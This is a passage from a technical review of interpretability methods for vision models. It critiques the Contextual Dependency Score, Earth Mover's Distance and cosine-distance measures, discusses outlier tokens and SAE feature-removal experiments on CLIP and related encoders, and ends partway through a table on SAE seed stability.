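Image generators can draw a new scene with light and perspective that suit the fixed object, but they may redraw the object too. *Couple to Control* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make eight pictures with different backgrounds around the same object, then measures the pixel error inside the object and the roughness along its border. Fixing only the part of the generator's starting point that corresponds to the object gave varied and natural-looking backgrounds, but much larger errors in the object. A picture can therefore look natural even if the region meant to stay fixed has changed. Copying the original pixels back would fix the error but could bring back the seam along the object's border.

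*Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026), which replaces backgrounds to train object detectors, reports that some generators also added extra objects suggested by the one in the foreground. A generator given the flank of a dog might well put a second dog on the beach. A whole-dog feature could then stay active, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it responds to fur alone. The prompts in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) specify consistent lighting and list seams and shadows among the things to avoid, but prompting doesn't guarantee the result.

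Two studies that erase objects and fill the gap with a generator suggest useful checks. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeats its experiment with a very different generator, making 1,306 new pictures, and finds the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the habits of one generator caused the result. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) adds placebo edits, in which the generator redraws a piece of background as large as the object and leaves the object intact. In two models, the placebos moved the log-odds of the answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of yes and no) by 0.32 to 0.41. Erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8, so editing alone had about a tenth of the effect.

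That ratio won't carry over to background replacement, which redraws most of the picture. A fair placebo would redraw the whole background with the same kind of scene. The edited pictures also need checking for traces of the old content. In 20 of 100 edited pictures from *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, an object detector still found the object the generator had supposedly erased. A replaced background could also leave traces, such as coloured light on the dog's fur.

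### The same text in two scenes

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, tested whether a scene changes how a model reads a misspelt word, such as "ieopard" for "leopard". For each of 150 such words, they made a pair of images, each 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Both images contain the same opaque patch of text with a red outline, at the same place and scale. One scene supports the usual word, while the other presents the string as an identifier to be copied exactly. The patch includes its own background, so the edges of the letters don't need to be blended into the scene.

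Cheng and colleagues asked eleven models to return only the text in the red outline. They counted an answer as literal if it matched the printed string, canonical if it gave the usual spelling, and "other" if it did neither. The rewriting rate is the percentage of answers that were canonical. "Rewriting" describes only the answer, since a model may never have read the printed letters correctly. The difference below is the rate in the supporting scene minus the rate in the identifier scene, in percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from resampling the pairs. As a control, they also replaced the scene with grey. This makes the two images of a pair identical, so there is only one grey result per word.

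| Model | Identifier scene (%) | Supporting scene (%) | Difference and interval | Grey (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.3 | 17.3 | +10.0 (4.0 to 16.0) | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 16.0 | +8.0 (2.0 to 14.7) | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 (−2.0 to 2.0) | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 (−2.0 to 2.0) | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.0 | 2.7 | +0.7 (−1.3 to 3.3) | 1.3 |
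| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 4.0 | 8.0 | +4.0 (0.7 to 8.0) | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 12.0 | 15.3 | +3.3 (−1.3 to 8.0) | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 10.7 | 12.7 | +2.0 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 15.3 | 22.0 | +6.7 (2.0 to 12.0) | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 7.3 | 16.7 | +9.3 (4.7 to 14.7) | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 6.7 | 10.0 | +3.3 (−0.7 to 7.3) | 6.0 |

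On average, rewriting rose from 6.85 to 11.15 per cent when the scene supported the usual word. It increased in nine of the eleven models, but only five of the intervals lie wholly above zero, and Cheng and colleagues didn't correct the intervals for testing multiple models. The largest effect, in GPT-5.2, was 15 more rewritten words out of 150. The scenes differ in appearance as well as meaning, so the test shows that something outside the patch affects the answer but doesn't identify what it is.

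The grey control gives a strange result in two models. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct rewrote 36.7 per cent of the words on grey, more than twice its rate in the supporting scene. Comparing only these two conditions would suggest that the scene made the model read more faithfully, but comparing the two real scenes suggests the opposite.

Grey had a different effect when Cheng and colleagues tested four other models on a larger set of 781 images, where rewriting fell by 6.5 to 20.1 percentage points. With Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, it fell from 44.4 to 24.3 per cent with grey and to 7.6 per cent with a crop of the text. The crop also changed the framing and the size of the letters, so the extra improvement may have little to do with removing the scene.

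### What the answers leave open about the tokens

A model that answers questions about a picture can use tokens from the whole picture, so a changed answer doesn't show that the tokens of the fixed region changed. In the "ieopard" example, tokens from a leopard elsewhere in the scene could change the answer even if the tokens for the text stayed the same. Meivar and Avidan's test is more informative on this point because it averages only tokens from the object and its edge, but the average can't show which patches changed.

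An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the tokens stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same rewriting rate in both scenes, but its tokens could have changed a lot while the word it produced stayed the same.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, measured both answers and internal values. They showed two models, LLaVA and InternVL, 2,392 objects in their full scenes and on a grey background. At every layer, they compared the object's tokens between the two images, using only patches entirely inside the object to avoid those at the outline that contain both object and background. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, so the tokens changed considerably in both.

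Without the scene, LLaVA, whose tokens changed more, identified more objects correctly (71 per cent instead of 62), while InternVL identified fewer (76 instead of 91). Similarity rose through the layers in LLaVA and fell in InternVL. The answers alone would not have revealed these internal patterns. The comparison of answers is also confounded, because the question for the grey images told the models that the background was masked.

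Even the direct measurement mixes the effect of removing the scene with the effect of adding grey. Vilas and colleagues had no control edit that changed the background but kept the same kind of scene, so it's hard to judge how much of the drop from 1 to 0.57 comes from the scene's content.

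## Turning the difference between two images into a score

Running the model on both images of a pair gives two tokens for every shared patch and, with an SAE, two activation maps for every feature. Cosine distance compares the two tokens of a single patch. The Earth Mover's Distance (EMD) compares where a feature is active across the whole shared region. The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) of Ro and colleagues is an average of such distances.

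### Cosine distance between two tokens

Let *u* and *v* be the tokens for one patch in the two images, taken from the same layer. Kumar and Jain give the patch the score

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of *u*. The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the score runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. In the smallest DINOv2 model, background patches near an object had an average score of 0.284 after the fifth layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees.

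Dividing by the two lengths removes any effect of length, so a token that triples in length but keeps its direction scores 0. A token could therefore become an outlier in one image and still score low if its direction barely changed.

A small distance can also be misleading, because the tokens of a vision transformer tend to point in similar directions. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes them as lying in a narrow cone, and subtracts the image's mean token from each one before comparing them. For example, the cosine distance between the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) is only 0.02, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions, with a distance of 2. In an overlapping pair, the experimenter should subtract the same mean from both images, because subtracting each image's own mean would remove any change that the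 new context makes equally to all tokens.

### Earth Mover's Distance between two maps

To compare two activation maps of one feature, the experimenter divides each map by its total, so that its values sum to one. The results, P and Q, show how the feature's activation is spread over the shared patches. The earth mover's distance (EMD) between them is the least work needed to turn P into Q by moving activation between patches, where the work is each amount moved times the distance it moves, summed over all moves.

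Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, used the EMD to compare maps of where people look in a picture. Their formula uses flows, where f(i, j) is the amount moved from place *i* to place *j*. For two maps that each sum to one, it becomes

EMD(P, Q) = minimum over f of the sum of f(i, j) · d(i, j)

No flow may be negative, the flows out of patch *i* must add up to P(i), and the flows into patch *j* must add up to Q(j). Ro and colleagues set d(i, j) to the straight-line distance between the patches on the grid, so side-by-side neighbours are 1 apart and diagonal neighbours 1.41.

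If the feature is active on only one patch in each image, the EMD is the distance between those two patches. With more active patches, different changes can give the same value. The EMD is 3 if a peak moves three patches, but also if 70 per cent of the activation stays in place and 30 per cent moves ten patches.

### The Contextual Dependency Score

Ro and colleagues calculate a feature's CDS in four steps:

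1. Find the k images on which the feature is most active. They use k = 5 and search the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by category.
2. Make a pair of crops from each image with SCC, using s = 1.
3. Run the model on both crops and compute the feature's activation map over the shared patches of each. Each map has p − s by p − s values.
4. Divide each map by its total, compute the EMD between the two maps, and divide it by the diagonal of the shared grid, (p − s)√2. The CDS is the average of the k results.

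As a formula,

CDS = (1/k) · sum over the k images of EMD / ((p − s)√2)

For CLIP-B/16, the shared grid is 13 by 13 and its diagonal is 13√2, or 18.4 patches. Suppose the "dog" feature has a single peak in each crop, and the peak moves three patches to the right relative to the photograph. That image scores 3 / 18.4 = 0.163. The CDS is 0.163 if the peak moves this far in all five images, and 0.033 if it doesn't move in the other four. The highest possible score is 0.92 rather than 1, because the centres of patches in opposite corners are only 12√2, or 17.0, patches apart.

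Ro and colleagues divide the features of each model into a low-CDS group and a high-CDS group, which they interpret as local and global. They chose the cut-offs from each model's own histogram of scores. Multiplying a cut-off by the diagonal gives the distance that a single peak would have to move, on average, to reach it:

| Model | Shared grid | Diagonal in patches | Score if a peak moves 3 patches | Cut-off | Equivalent move of a single peak |
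|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 13 × 13 | 18.4 | 0.163 | 0.14 | 2.6 patches (41 pixels) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 15 × 15 | 21.2 | 0.141 | 0.20 | 4.2 patches (59 pixels) |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 23 × 23 | 32.5 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 4.2 patches (59 pixels) |

A feature whose peak always moves three patches would therefore count as global in CLIP-B/16 and local in the other two models. The cut-offs for the two larger models, 0.20 and 0.13, correspond to the same distance in patches.

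Ro and colleagues divide by the diagonal to make scores comparable between models. This works if activation moves by a fixed fraction of the picture, but not if it moves by a fixed number of patches. For example, the shift is always one patch along each axis, so a feature tied to a grid cell would score 1/13 in CLIP-B/16 and 1/23 in CLIP-L/14-336px.

### What normalisation hides

Dividing each map by its total discards the strength of the activation. Suppose a feature has activations of 8 and 4 on two patches in the first crop, and 4 and 2 on the same patches in the second. Both maps become ⅔ and ⅓, so the EMD is zero. It would still be zero if the activations in the second crop were 0.08 and 0.04. The CDS can therefore rate a feature as perfectly stable even when a change of context nearly switches it off.

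A feature whose map is even in both crops also scores zero. For example, a feature for indoor scenes might be equally active on all 169 shared patches in both crops. It would rank among the most local features in the dictionary by CDS, even though it could draw on the whole room.

Bylinskii and colleagues used a version of the EMD that does respond to changes in strength. It adds a penalty equal to the difference between the two totals times the largest distance on the grid. To use it here, the experimenter would divide both maps by the total of the first. If a feature's activation halved everywhere in CLIP-B/16, the penalty would then be 0.5 × 17.0 = 8.5 patches, or 0.46 after division by the diagonal. A single peak would have to move more than halfway across the grid to add as much to the score, so the penalty can easily outweigh the effect of movement. Reporting the feature's total activation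 in each crop alongside the CDS would separate changes in strength from movement.

The EMD also changes little when the losses are scattered. Bylinskii and colleagues took maps of where people looked and set a random share of the above-average pixels to zero. With half of those pixels gone, the EMD had moved only 3 per cent of the way from a perfect score to chance, while a score based on correlation had moved 30 per cent. Each gap can be filled from nearby pixels, which adds little to the EMD. These maps were smooth and had many pixels, so the EMD would probably change more for a sparse SAE map on a 13 by 13 grid.

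If a feature is inactive on every shared patch in one crop, its total is zero and the score is undefined. This is common on ordinary images. About 30 of 24,576 features are active on a typical token, so an average feature is active on only about 0.2 patches out of the 169 shared in an average image. Choosing the images that activate the feature most strongly makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

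Ro and colleagues don't give a rule for scoring empty maps. Their low and high groups for CLIP-B/16, with 17,329 and 7,247 features, add up to the entire dictionary, so every feature received a score, including any that had an empty map. The choice of rule could decide which group such a feature joins. Counting an empty map as no change would add a zero to the feature's average. If the software instead replaced the empty map with a uniform one, a single peak at the centre of the other map would score 0.27, and a peak anywhere else would score more.

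The calculation excludes activation outside the shared region. Suppose that in the first crop a feature has an activation of 9 on a patch in the top row, which the second crop doesn't contain, and an activation of 1 on a shared patch. Only the activation of 1 enters the map, and dividing by the map's total gives it full weight. The score then depends on a minor part of the feature's response, weighted as if it were the whole response.

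Cosine distance has almost the opposite strengths to the CDS. It measures changes in what a token contains, even if no feature's peak has moved. It also covers the whole token, whereas the CDS can't reflect changes in the 10 to 18 per cent of the variation in the CLIP tokens that the SAEs of Ro and colleagues leave unexplained. But cosine distance is a poor measure of change in any one feature. If 30 features contribute equally to a token along perpendicular directions and one of them halves, the cosine distance is only 0.004. It also doesn't show where activation moves, because it compares each patch only with the same patch in the other image.

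### What score to expect by chance

A CDS of 0.163 is hard to interpret without knowing what a feature would score if its location were unrelated to the shared pixels. According to MathWorld's *Square Line Picking*, two random points in a square of side 1 are 0.521 apart on average. Dividing by the diagonal, √2, gives a baseline of about 0.37 for a single peak that lands on a random patch in each crop, whatever the grid size. The published cut-offs of 0.13 to 0.20 are between a third and just over half of this baseline.

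The figure of 0.37 applies only to single peaks. Broader maps overlap even when they are unrelated, and two uniform maps always score zero, so each feature needs a baseline suited to the shape of its maps. Bylinskii and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. When they took the map of where people looked in a picture, its EMD averaged 6.35 against a uniform map and 4.59 against the map from another, randomly chosen picture. The second score was lower because people tend to look near the centre of any picture.

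The same approach would work for the CDS. An experimenter could compare a feature's map from the first crop of one photograph with its map from the second crop of another. If pairs from the same photograph scored no lower than these mismatched pairs, sharing pixels would evidently not make the feature's maps more similar.

Another possible baseline is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this check for interpretability methods in general and notes that SAEs can find apparently meaningful features even in untrained transformers. Computing the CDS for an SAE trained on a CLIP model with random weights would show whether the low and high groups depend on what CLIP has learned.

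However, an untrained network sets a very low baseline for cosine distance. In the three that Kumar and Jain tested, cropping the image changed the tokens by average distances of only 0.01 to 0.02, which almost any trained model would exceed.

Kumar and Jain's main claim is about a difference between regions, so it needs a different control. After the fifth layer, the cosine distance for background patches near an object was 1.35 times that for patches farther away. When they slid the object outlines at least 48 pixels across the picture and repeated the calculation, the ratio fell to 0.91. The higher scores therefore depended on where the outlines were, although sliding the outlines also moved them away from the centre of the picture, where objects tend to be.

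### Choosing the images and how many to use

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, so the CDS describes a feature on the 0.01 per cent of images where it is most active. The feature can behave differently on the rest. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which generates descriptions for single units of older image networks, found that the descriptions fitted the top 0.1 per cent of images well. Images from the top 1 or 5 per cent began to show quite different subjects, though simple properties such as colour were more consistent.

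In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features in two recent vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They tested how much can be learned about a feature from the images that activate it most strongly. They showed these images to a GPT-5.6 model and asked it which of two new pictures would activate the feature more. The two pictures were similar but had very different activations. GPT-5.6 was right in 61 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the vision model and the photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it was also shown images with low activation, it was right in 68 to 77 per cent.

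The strongest examples also depend on the collection searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that the sentences that most activated a unit of a language model suggested one clear meaning in one collection of text and a different meaning in another. Likewise, the five images that most activate a "dog" feature might be close-ups of fur in one photo collection and whole dogs in another, so the feature's CDS could differ between the two collections.

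One remedy is to sample across the range of activation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divides a feature's activating examples into ten bands by strength and reports results for each band. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also uses examples from different levels of activation to generate descriptions. Computing a CDS for each band would show whether a feature that stays in place at its strongest activations also stays in place at weaker ones, though weaker activations would produce more empty maps.

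With only five images, the score also depends heavily on which ones are chosen. Suppose a feature's single peak stays in place in 70 per cent of photographs and moves to a random position in the other 30 per cent. Over many photographs, its CDS would be 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11, below the cut-off of 0.14 for CLIP-B/16. With five photographs chosen at random, its CDS would exceed the cut-off about one time in three. With 50, the chance would be about 14 per cent, and with 200, about 2 per cent. But the validation set has only 50 photographs of each category, so for a feature specific to one category, most of the 200 would show something else.

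Averages over many features can conceal such errors. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of four automatic interpretability scores for language model features. Reliability here is the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between features, so 1 is ideal. When they drew new random examples for each feature, two of the scores had a reliability of about zero. In one model, a third score averaged between 0.655 and 0.688 on each of four collections of text, but its reliability across the collections was only 0.15. Similarly, the histogram of CDS values could look the same with five other images per feature even if many features changed groups. Computing the CDS on two separate sets of images and comparing the results feature by feature would test this.

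### Patches from one image are not independent

Kumar and Jain's 1.4 million patch comparisons come from only 900 photographs. If a crop removes a dog's head, every patch on the flank loses the same context, and the patches also exchange information through attention. Their scores will tend to be correlated, so a thousand patches from one photograph provide much less evidence than a thousand patches each from a different photograph.

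A standard formula for the effective number of observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of observations, m the number from each image and ρ the correlation between two observations from the same image. Kumar and Jain have about 1,556 per photograph. If the correlation were only 0.05, their 1.4 million comparisons would be worth about 17,800 independent ones, and an interval that ignored the correlation would be about nine times too narrow. Taking more crops from the same photographs would hardly help.

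Kumar and Jain therefore compute their intervals over images, using a method called the bootstrap. They draw 900 photographs at random from the original 900, allowing repeats, and keep all the patches of each one drawn. They recalculate the result for many such draws and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The EMD already combines all the patches of a pair into a single number, so a CDS with k = 5 is based on five observations rather than 5 × 169 = 845. A bootstrap over five images is crude because it allows only 126 different draws. Features aren't independent either. In CLIP-B/16, 24,576 features with five images each make 122,880 selections from 50,000 photographs, so many features must share images. An interval for the difference between two groups of features should therefore also come from resampling photographs, keeping together all the features that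 use the same photograph.

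## What shifted crops showed about CLIP features

Ro and colleagues used the Shifted Context Crop on three CLIP image encoders, first to test whether outlier tokens stay on the same patches and then to sort SAE features by their CDS. They trained one SAE per encoder on final-layer tokens, taking four random patch tokens from every photograph in ImageNet's training set, or about five million tokens. Each SAE has 32 features per token dimension, which comes to 24,576 features for CLIP-B/16 and 32,768 for each of the two larger encoders.

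### Outlier tokens change places

For the outlier experiment, which doesn't need an SAE, Ro and colleagues made a pair of crops with s = 1 from each of 1,000 validation photographs, one per category. They recorded the CLS token's final-layer attention weights on the patches in both crops. Within the shared region, they separated the weights on outlier tokens from the rest, divided each set by its total, and computed the EMD between the two crops.

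Ro and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base-size versions of DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3. SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, while DeiT3 learned from images with category labels. They used a layer shortly before the last for DINOv2 and DeiT3. The table gives the average over all attention heads, measured in patches.

| Model | EMD, other tokens | EMD, outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
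| CLIP-B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| DeiT3 | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.75 | 7.18 |

In all six models, attention to outliers moved much further than attention to other tokens. The gap was even wider in individual CLIP heads that attend strongly to meaningful objects. In one such head of CLIP-L/14, the EMD was 4.40 for outliers and 0.80 for other tokens.

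A single, randomly placed peak would move about 6.8 patches on average in CLIP-B/16, 7.8 in CLIP-L/14 and 12.0 in CLIP-L/14-336px. The outliers in CLIP-B/16 moved about four-fifths of that distance, while those in CLIP-L/14-336px moved less than half of it. The results for CLIP-L/14-336px also vary widely (5.18 ± 4.17), which suggests that the outliers stay in place in some photographs and move far in others.

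The comparison with other tokens probably exaggerates the difference. An image has few outliers, so their map has only a few peaks, and losing one can change the whole map. The other tokens cover most of the shared region, so their maps overlap even if many details differ. A fairer comparison would compute the EMD for the same number of ordinary tokens as outliers, using the most-attended ones in each crop.

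The length threshold adds to the problem. In CLIP-L/14, a token of length 99 in one crop and 101 in the other appears in the outlier map of only the second crop, although it has hardly changed. The EMD can also be large when the outliers stay the same but attention shifts between them. The study's heat maps of token length do show the outliers themselves on different patches, but only for a few example images.

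Ro and colleagues also varied the size of the shift on CLIP-L/14-336px. The shared grid shrinks as s grows, so the last column below gives the outlier EMD divided by the grid's diagonal, as in the CDS.

| Shifting factor s | EMD, other tokens | EMD, outlier tokens | Outlier EMD / diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.490 | 5.179 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.745 | 6.752 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.842 | 6.869 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.855 | 6.876 | 0.24 |
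| 5 | 1.915 | 5.811 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.958 | 5.533 | 0.22 |

Outliers moved about three to four times as far as other tokens at every shift, so the main result doesn't depend on using s = 1. Ro and colleagues suggest that the outlier EMD falls after s = 4 because a smaller overlap leaves less context for forming outliers. That explanation is doubtful, since each crop still gives the model all 576 patches and only the measured region gets smaller. The smaller region explains part of the fall, but its sides shrink by just 10 per cent between s = 4 and s = 6, while the outlier EMD drops by 20 per cent.

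### Features with low and high scores

In all three CLIP encoders, the histogram of CDS values has one tall peak at low scores and smaller, separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed each encoder's cut-off between the tall peak and the others. This gives 17,329 low-CDS and 7,247 high-CDS features in CLIP-B/16, 27,887 and 4,881 in CLIP-L/14, and 22,323 and 10,445 in CLIP-L/14-336px. The high-CDS group contains nearly a third of the features in two of the encoders, although they describe it as relatively small. The base-size DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3 models also have most of their features at low scores and a separate set at high scores.

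The separate peaks may reflect distinct kinds of feature, but the scoring could also produce them. If the software gives a fixed score whenever one of the two maps is empty, features will tend to cluster around different values depending on how many of their five images get that score. A histogram that leaves out features with any such images would show whether the peaks remain.

The two groups respond very differently to outliers. The table shows the average activation per token, evidently summed over all the features in a group.

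| Model | Token type | Low-CDS group | High-CDS group | High-CDS share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Other | 31.5 | 1.7 | 5% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Outlier | 10.4 | 83.5 | 89% |
| CLIP-L/14 | Other | 52.4 | 2.7 | 5% |
| CLIP-L/14 | Outlier | 25.4 | 171.6 | 87% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Other | 50.9 | 8.9 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Outlier | 89.3 | 173.7 | 66% |

High-CDS features are therefore mostly features of outlier tokens. This follows almost directly from the first experiment, because a feature that is active mainly on outliers must move when the outliers move. CLIP-L/14-336px separates the groups least clearly, and even its low-CDS features are more active on outliers than on other tokens. Ro and colleagues observed that many of its background patches have long tokens, and suggest that outliers share some low-CDS features with the ordinary background around them.

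The choice of images may strengthen the link, because outlier tokens tend to produce large activations. If a feature usually marks fur but is sometimes active on an outlier, all five of its top images could be ones where it was active on outliers. Its CDS would then be high even if its activation stayed on the fur in every other photograph.

For the other three model families, Ro and colleagues also gave each token a score, the average CDS of its active features weighted by their activations. A token with equal activation from two features scoring 0.02 and 0.30 would score 0.16. When they sorted tokens by length, the average score rose steeply among the longest ones. This is the same association between outliers and high-CDS features, measured per token.

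One low-CDS feature in CLIP-L/14-336px scores 0.017, equivalent to a single peak moving about half a patch. A high-CDS example scores 0.322, equivalent to a peak moving more than ten patches. In the published examples, low-CDS features mark particular objects or visual details, and the images that activate them most strongly look alike. High-CDS features have more diffuse maps, and their top images often have less in common, although some sets are still broadly related.

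Such pictures are weak evidence without a control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares features from trained SAEs on another CLIP model with those from SAEs that have random weights. In two of the four layers, some trained features matched clearer concepts, but many in the other two were ambiguous, so the trained SAEs did not always stand out from the random ones.

### Removing one group at a time

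Ro and colleagues next tested what each group contributes to three tasks. To remove a group G from a token *t*, they subtract the part of the SAE's reconstruction that comes from that group:

t′ = t − sum over the features j in G of a(j)·d(j)

As before, a(j) is the activation and d(j) is the dictionary vector. The reduced token keeps the other group's contribution and everything the SAE did not reconstruct. Ro and colleagues then normalised the tokens and left CLIP unchanged. They trained separate linear probes on the original tokens and on each reduced version, so each probe could adapt to what remained.

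For ImageNet classification, the probe receives the average of an image's patch tokens and predicts one of 1,000 categories. For ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, the probe assigns a category to every pixel. The score (mIoU) is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. For NYUd, a collection of indoor scenes, the probe estimates the distance to every pixel, and the score is the error in those estimates (RMSE), so lower is better.

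| Model | Tokens | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K mIoU (%) | NYUd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Original | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16 | High-CDS features removed | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Low-CDS features removed | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Original | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| CLIP-L/14 | High-CDS features removed | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Low-CDS features removed | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.888 |
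| CLIP-L/14-336px | Original | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | High-CDS features removed | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | Low-CDS features removed | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-CDS group harmed segmentation most, lowering the score by 38 to 55 per cent. It also raised the depth error by 7 to 11 per cent. Removing the high-CDS group made little difference to segmentation. The score fell slightly in two of the three encoders, although Ro and colleagues describe the result as comparable to the original or slightly better.

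Ro and colleagues found similar results in the other model families. The segmentation score without low-CDS features fell from 25.3 to 15.5 in DINOv2, from 26.5 to 8.4 in DeiT3 and from 35.6 to 16.9 in SigLIP 2. It changed by less than one point in each model without high-CDS features. The depth error rose by 12 to 26 per cent without low-CDS features and changed by less than 1 per cent without high-CDS features.

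### Better classification with fewer features

Removing high-CDS features improved classification accuracy in all three CLIP encoders, and also in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3 at each of the three sizes tested. This is harder to explain, because if these features carry information about the whole image, one would expect removing them to lower accuracy in classifying whole images.

The improvement must come from the reduced tokens being easier for the linear probe to use, as Ro and colleagues also suggest. The reduced tokens can't add information, because they can be computed from the original tokens and the SAE. High-CDS features may therefore contain useful information that the probe doesn't need.

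A more specific explanation is that averaging the tokens gives long ones more influence than short ones. In CLIP-L/14, the total activation is about 197 on an outlier and 55 on an ordinary token, so one outlier may count as much as three or four ordinary patches, even though it usually sits on plain background. Removing the high-CDS features would reduce this influence. But in CLIP-L/14-336px, which improved the most of the three encoders, the tokens at outlier positions stayed relatively long after the removal. Leaving the outlier tokens out of the average, without using an SAE, would test the explanation directly.

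In CLIP-L/14-336px, removing the *low*-CDS features also improved accuracy, from 80.69 to 82.89 per cent, the best result for any encoder. Ro and colleagues conclude that the remaining representation, dominated by high-CDS features, is very useful for classification. They suggest that these features may become more valuable as model size or input resolution increases. In the other model families, removing low-CDS features always lowered accuracy, but generally by less in larger models.

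The remaining tokens also contain the SAE's reconstruction error, which could account for some of the probe's accuracy. In CLIP-L/14-336px, the SAE leaves 11.5 per cent of the variation in the tokens unexplained. The low-CDS group supplies 85 per cent of the activation on ordinary tokens, so the error may be a large part of what is left after that group is removed. The error can't explain the whole pattern, because it is larger in CLIP-L/14 (17.6 per cent), where removing the same group lowered accuracy. Training a probe on tokens with *every* SAE feature removed would show how much the error contributes. Without that result, we can't treat 82.89 per cent as a measure of what high-CDS features can do.

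### Weaknesses in the removal test

The two removals differ greatly in size. In the three CLIP encoders, the low-CDS group contains 68 to 85 per cent of the features and supplies 85 to 95 per cent of the activation on ordinary tokens. Removing that much of what the SAE finds in a patch would probably harm segmentation whichever features were chosen. The high-CDS group supplies only 5 to 15 per cent, so removing it leaves most patches almost unchanged.

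Removing a random group of features as a control would show how much of the damage comes from the quantity removed. Matching the groups by number isn't enough, because some features are far more active than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* when they compared two groups of language model features. They removed four times as many features from the less active group, to make the total activation roughly equal, and repeated the random draw ten times. For CLIP, one could remove random low-CDS features until they accounted for the same activation on ordinary tokens as the high-CDS group. If segmentation then stayed near its original score, the small effect of removing high-CDS features would be weak evidence about their role.

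Ro and colleagues also report the removal test at only one cut-off per encoder, which they set by eye. Removing the features in ten bands of increasing CDS would avoid choosing a cut-off, and would show whether the effect changes gradually or at a particular score. It would also make the encoders easier to compare, because the high-CDS group in CLIP-L/14-336px is more than twice as large as in CLIP-L/14, so removing the low-CDS features is not the same test in both.

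Each reported score is the best of five training runs with randomly chosen settings, selected on the validation set, which favours lucky runs. If the accuracy of single runs had a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two best-of-five results would vary by about half a point from luck alone. The 0.46-point gain in CLIP-L/14 could therefore easily be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain improvements in all twelve models, and it can't explain segmentation scores that fall by half. Reporting all five runs would help readers judge whether the smaller differences are real.

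The depth test has a further limitation because its probe also receives the CLS token, which Ro and colleagues attach to every patch token and leave unchanged when they remove features. Information about the whole scene therefore remains available after they remove the high-CDS group, and they note that this may be why the depth error didn't rise. The result shows that depth estimation can do without these features when the CLS token is present, but it can't show that depth estimation can do without global information.

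### Would another SAE give the same scores?

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Ro and colleagues report results from a single SAE per encoder, so a feature's CDS could reflect that training run rather than CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of the features in an SAE trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 features, also appeared with another seed.

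Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison in *Beyond SAEs*. They trained the same type of SAE on the second-to-last layer of CLIP-B/16, with three seeds and about 32 active features per token. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the dictionary vectors matched as closely as possible. They measured the average cosine similarity of the paired vectors and the correlation between the paired features' activations. Both would be 1 if the two SAEs had learned the same features.

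| Features per token entry | CLIP-B/16, vectors | CLIP-B/16, activations | DINOv2, vectors | DINOv2, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
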